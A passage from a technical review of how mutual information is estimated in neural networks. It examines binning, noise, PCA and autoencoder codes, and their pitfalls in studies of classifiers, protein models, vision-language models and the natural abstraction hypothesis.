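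The true MI with the input cannot have fallen, because in a deterministic network like this one it is either constant or infinite. Geiger (2020) reviewed the many follow-up studies in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and concluded that the compression was geometric. During training, the activations for different inputs can form tight clusters or shrink towards a point, so more of them share a bin and the estimate falls. Training tends to push tanh outputs towards their limits of −1 and 1, which leaves most bins nearly empty. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and tend to grow, so they spread over more fixed-width bins and the estimate rises. This would explain why several groups found compression in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks trained on the same data.

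Binning also distorts comparisons between layers. In one network that Geiger describes, the estimated MI with the input was always higher in the fourth hidden layer than in the third, although the fourth layer receives only the third layer's output. The third layer had two neurons and the fourth had twelve, so the fourth had far more combinations of bins to distinguish the inputs.

Geiger warns that results from different estimators are not comparable, and finds the evidence against a link between compression and performance on new data more convincing than the evidence for it. Some networks remain almost invertible on their data throughout training and still classify well.

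The choice of bins can also hide compression. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, trained the same small architecture with ReLU neurons. The largest activation differed by a factor of up to 100 between layers and epochs (passes through the training data), so with one set of bins for the whole run, all of a layer's activations could fall in the lowest bin. They refitted the bins for every layer and epoch so that each bin held the same number of distinct values. They also tried adding noise, and adjusted its size in a similar way. Both changes revealed compression that fixed bins and fixed noise had understated or missed. The behaviour varied widely over 50 random starting points, as some networks compressed first and fitted later, some only fitted, and some did neither.

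Refitting the noise level during training changes the mutual information (MI) being measured, not just the accuracy of the estimate. If all of a layer's activations double and the added noise is small and fixed, the MI with the input rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for each independent coordinate. If the noise doubles too, the MI does not change. Chelombiev and colleagues describe scaling the noise variance with the largest activation, in which case doubling the activations would add 0.35 nats per coordinate. The same network has a different MI curve over training under each choice.

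Using noise that is already part of the network avoids this arbitrary choice. Adilova and colleagues studied networks trained with Gaussian dropout. In one layer of LeNet, a small image classifier, their estimator showed clear compression, whereas binning did not. They regard their results as a strong but not conclusive indication of a compression phase.

### An MNIST classifier with four-number codes

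Butakov and colleagues tested the claim on a larger network by compressing the activations first. Their classifier for MNIST digits had three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Gaussian dropout after each layer, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.001, kept the MI finite. They trained the classifier on 50,000 images for 300 epochs, using this procedure:

1. Train an autoencoder on the images once, and keep a four-number code for each image.
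2. At each epoch, collect every layer's activations and fit a new PCA to each layer, keeping four components.
3. Use WKL to estimate the MI between the layer codes and the image codes, and between the layer codes and the digit labels.

Butakov and colleagues found no clear large-scale compression phase. Their estimates suggested several shorter phases of fitting and compression, and the number of phases seemed to vary between layers. The first switch from fitting to compression coincided with a faster drop in the classifier's loss, but they say this apparent connection needs more evidence.

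The main weakness is that the image codes have only four dimensions. Butakov and colleagues cite an intrinsic dimension of about 12 to 13 for MNIST images, so their codes leave out at least eight of the dimensions along which the images vary. They add that 3 to 10 coordinates can hold the main features.

The MI between compressed codes can miss a large loss of information. Suppose an image consists of 12 independent Gaussian coordinates, and a layer encodes each one with noise whose variance is a thousandth of the coordinate's. Each coordinate contributes ½ ln 1001, or 3.45 nats, so the MI between the image and the layer is about 41 nats. If the codes keep only four of the coordinates, the MI between them is at most 14 nats. If the layer lost the other eight coordinates during training, the true MI would fall from 41 to 14 nats, but the MI between the codes would not change.

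The experiment is therefore weak evidence against compression, since it could detect only changes in how the layers encode four features of each image. The 95% confidence intervals on the plots don't account for this limitation, because they cover only the scatter of the WKL estimate. The label estimates are less vulnerable, since ten classes can easily form ten separate clusters in four dimensions.

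### When every layer and epoch has its own code

Butakov and colleagues fitted a new PCA for every layer and epoch, so the code could switch from one feature to another, as in the earlier example of two layers that differed only in scale. Such a switch could produce the pattern that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby predicted.

Suppose the input consists of two independent Gaussian features, A and B, and the label is the sign of B. The input is compressed to a one-dimensional code that keeps A. A layer encodes both features, each with noise equal to 1% of that feature's variance in the layer. During training, A's variance in the layer stays at 1 while B's grows from 0.5 to 2.

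With a code width of one, PCA first keeps A. The layer code then has 2.31 nats of MI with the input code and none with the label. Once B has the larger variance, PCA keeps B instead. The MI with the input code drops to zero, and the MI with the label rises to all the information the layer has about the label. The layer's information about the input and the label is the same as before, because the noise grew in proportion to B, but on an information plane the layer appears to have fitted the label and compressed the input.

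Refitting can also hide a real change. If a layer gradually drops one feature, PCA can replace it in the code with the next feature, and the estimate may barely change.

Fitting one PCA to the activations from all epochs together would give every epoch the same code, but that code might omit a feature that is prominent only briefly. This does not work across layers, because their coordinates have no common meaning. Keeping the input code the same across layers is easier. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes each image by the same 256 random features for every layer, then estimates MI with MINE, InfoNCE and a third neural estimator. The three estimators showed consistent trends, but they all used the same image code, so their agreement is not evidence that the code kept the relevant information.

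Even with a well-chosen code, the necessary width can vary with depth. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave a pretrained language model sequences from hidden Markov models, in which each visible symbol depends on a hidden state that changes over time. It then used probes to recover information about the hidden state from the principal components of the model's activations. About 64 to 128 components gave nearly the same accuracy as all 2,048. Probes with only a few components did worst in the middle layers, apparently because the information there was spread over many directions. A fixed code width of four or eight could therefore produce a dip in estimated information in the middle layers that the full activations do not have.

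Sequences with a less predictable link between state and symbol also needed more components, so keeping the same number for all data could exaggerate differences between easy and hard data. The plateau at about ten components in *Predicting Through Generation* may therefore not hold for other tasks.

*Information Preserving Dimensionality Reduction for Mutual Information Analysis of Deep Learning* (Namekawa and Tezuka, 2022) combined MINE with three compressors: PCA, a convolutional network and global average pooling, which replaces each channel of an image layer with its average over all positions. Compression made MINE's results more stable. PCA and pooling gave more stable results than the convolutional network and took much less computing time.

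Pooling has no settings to tune, and it applies the same function at every epoch, so it cannot create trends by refitting. But it discards position: if a channel is active on the left for one class and on the right for another, its average can be the same for both, and the code loses that difference. Namekawa and Tezuka's results suggested that pooling may underestimate MI, despite its stability.

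### Protein language models

Gowri and colleagues also used LMI to ask whether vectors from ProtTrans5, the protein language model in their species test, contain information about which proteins interact. The answer was not known beforehand. They took thousands of known pairs from a public database. Some pairs were a ligand and the receptor it binds to, and others were a kinase (an enzyme that modifies other proteins) and its target. They estimated the mutual information between the two partners' vectors.

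| Type of pair | LMI estimate (bits) | Estimate after shuffling (bits) | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ligand–receptor | 2.8 | about 0 | 0.87 |
| Kinase–target | 0.8 | about 0 | 0.74 |

MINE's estimates indicated no dependence for either type.

The prediction scores come from a separate test. Gowri and colleagues held out 170 proteins, scored all 28,900 possible pairs, and checked whether the known pairs scored higher than the others. They repeated this for 20 random choices of proteins. A score of 0.87 means a random known pair outranks a random other pair 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the text of their preprint, Gowri and colleagues swapped these two scores, although they also wrote that ligand–receptor pairs were easier to predict. The published version matches the table.

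This test is good evidence that the dependence is real, because memorising known partners would not help with new proteins. One kinase can act on many targets, so the same protein can appear in several pairs. These repeats do not explain the dependence, because shuffling preserves them and the estimates still fell to about zero.

The sizes of the estimates are less certain. Partners would share 2.8 bits if, for example, ligands came from seven equally common families and each family bound only to its own family of receptors. An eight-coordinate code could capture these family matches but miss which member of a family binds to which receptor. LMI also used separately trained encoders for the two types of pair, and these may have lost different amounts of information. The prediction scores support the ranking, but they too depend on compressed vectors.

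### Language models that process text and images

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, two models that answer questions about images. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the image tokens and, separately, over the question tokens. They reduced these averages with PCA, keeping 95% of the variance, and used a normalizing flow to make the distributions closer to Gaussian. They then used a Gaussian formula to divide the information about the answer into four parts: what either average supplies on its own, what only the image average supplies, what only the question average supplies, and synergy, which is available only from the two together.

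At the last layer, about 82% of the information was only in the question average, about 6% was only in the image average, and less than 2% was synergy. Information found only in the image average peaked in early layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models translate visual information into the language tokens instead of combining visual and language information at the end.

The paper describes its estimates as a proxy, not exact values. The curves for the two models had a correlation above 0.96, but the same compression could have caused similar errors in both. Blocking the attention that carries information from the image to the question was a better check. The information found only in the image average then increased, as expected if it could no longer reach the question tokens.

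The low synergy is less convincing, because a Gaussian formula can miss synergy. In the earlier example of two coins and a label that records whether they agree, the coins supply 1 bit of synergy, but every correlation is zero, so the formula would give zero information even after transforming each variable separately. The 95% threshold could also bias the results, because a few very large activations can change how many components it keeps in different layers.

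Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed activations into discrete codes rather than short vectors. They trained a vector-quantised autoencoder, which compresses a block of activations from one or more layers and tokens, rounds the result to the nearest of K learned vectors, and uses that vector's number as the code. They estimated MI by counting how often each pair of codes occurred.

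Researchers found that models' activations before the output contained information about more distant tokens when the task required looking further ahead. The models also retained information about correct continuations that they did not produce.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues validated the compressor in a separate study. They interpret only relative values, because the MI between codes cannot exceed ln K and the codes discard detail. They divide each estimate by the largest one in the same experiment, but this does not correct for unequal losses. If two blocks each share 2 bits with the output, but their codes keep 1.5 and 0.5 bits, the normalised values are 1 and 0.33 instead of both being 1. They train one autoencoder for each family of blocks, which avoids refitting it for every comparison, but the autoencoder may still encode some blocks better than others.

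Counting also gives estimates that are too high when samples are scarce. For two independent codes with K equally common symbols and N samples, the average estimate is approximately

(K − 1)² / (2N) nats

With 64 symbols and 10,000 samples, this is 0.2 nats. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues analyse this error and provide a correction.

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for hidden groups of AI agents by estimating the MI between their activations, and the same bias can affect its estimates. For language models with 1,024 coordinates per activation vector, the method samples 32 neurons from each model, sorts each neuron's values into eight equally full bins, and averages the MI over pairs of single neurons. With 150 samples, the number given for the paper's smaller agents, two independent neurons would appear to share about 0.16 nats. The bias matters less when comparing pairs of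 agents with the same number of samples. The average also misses any dependence that appears only in combinations of neurons.

Some papers compress activations without calling the result a code. *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the MI between a text's activations and an "emotion space" at each layer, so it measures only information related to emotion. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) scales each activation vector to length 1 and describes it by its similarity to a set of random directions. This makes entropy estimates practical for large models, but discards the vector's length and blurs small differences in direction.

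*Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (Wang, Ding and Zou, 2025) measured how well the input tokens could be recovered from a model's activations. In decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time, the mutual information (MI) appeared to rise and then fall in the late layers. But the true MI between the input and the activations of all tokens together cannot rise from one layer to the next, because each layer depends only on the previous one. The apparent rise probably means that the tokens became easier to recover.

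### Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis

Part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the information about a system that is relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. For example, the exact positions of gas molecules in a container affect nearby molecules, but temperature, pressure and volume are almost all that matters to anything outside. If the hypothesis is correct, two distant variables should have a low dependence dimension.

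Using short codes to test whether a short summary is enough can mislead, because their width limits the possible estimates. Suppose X and Y share 100 independent Gaussian signals of 0.1 nats each, or 10 nats in total. Linear codes with eight coordinates can keep at most 0.8 nats. A researcher who got a stable estimate of 0.8 nats might conclude that a short summary was enough, although it missed 92% of the information.

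Widening the code helps only if the estimator can detect the additional signals. Gulati and colleagues' levelling-off method is less circular, because it can return a different number of dimensions for different data, but they confirmed its accuracy mainly on data with up to four dimensions. An estimate that levels off early could mean that the dependence has few dimensions or many weak ones.

Comparing different distances would be more informative. A researcher could measure the dependence dimension between activations at neighbouring tokens, and then between activations at tokens hundreds of words apart. If the method gave 30 for neighbouring tokens and 3 for distant ones, the code width could not be the reason for the 3. But signals tend to weaken with distance, and the weakest drop out of the estimate first, so the measured dimension could fall to 3 even if all 30 signals were still present.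 To rule this out, the researcher would have to plant 30 equally weak signals and show that the method finds them.

A more direct test checks whether a code Z is sufficient, meaning that X adds no information about Y once Z is known. Researchers can train one predictor on Z and another on both Z and X, then compare them on new data. If adding X improves the predictions, Z is probably not sufficient. If it does not, Z may be sufficient, or the second predictor may have missed a faint or complicated signal.

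If Y is a label with few classes, a short sufficient code always exists, so finding one is no evidence for the hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis requires a Y that could have depended on many dimensions of X, such as the activations for a distant passage of text.
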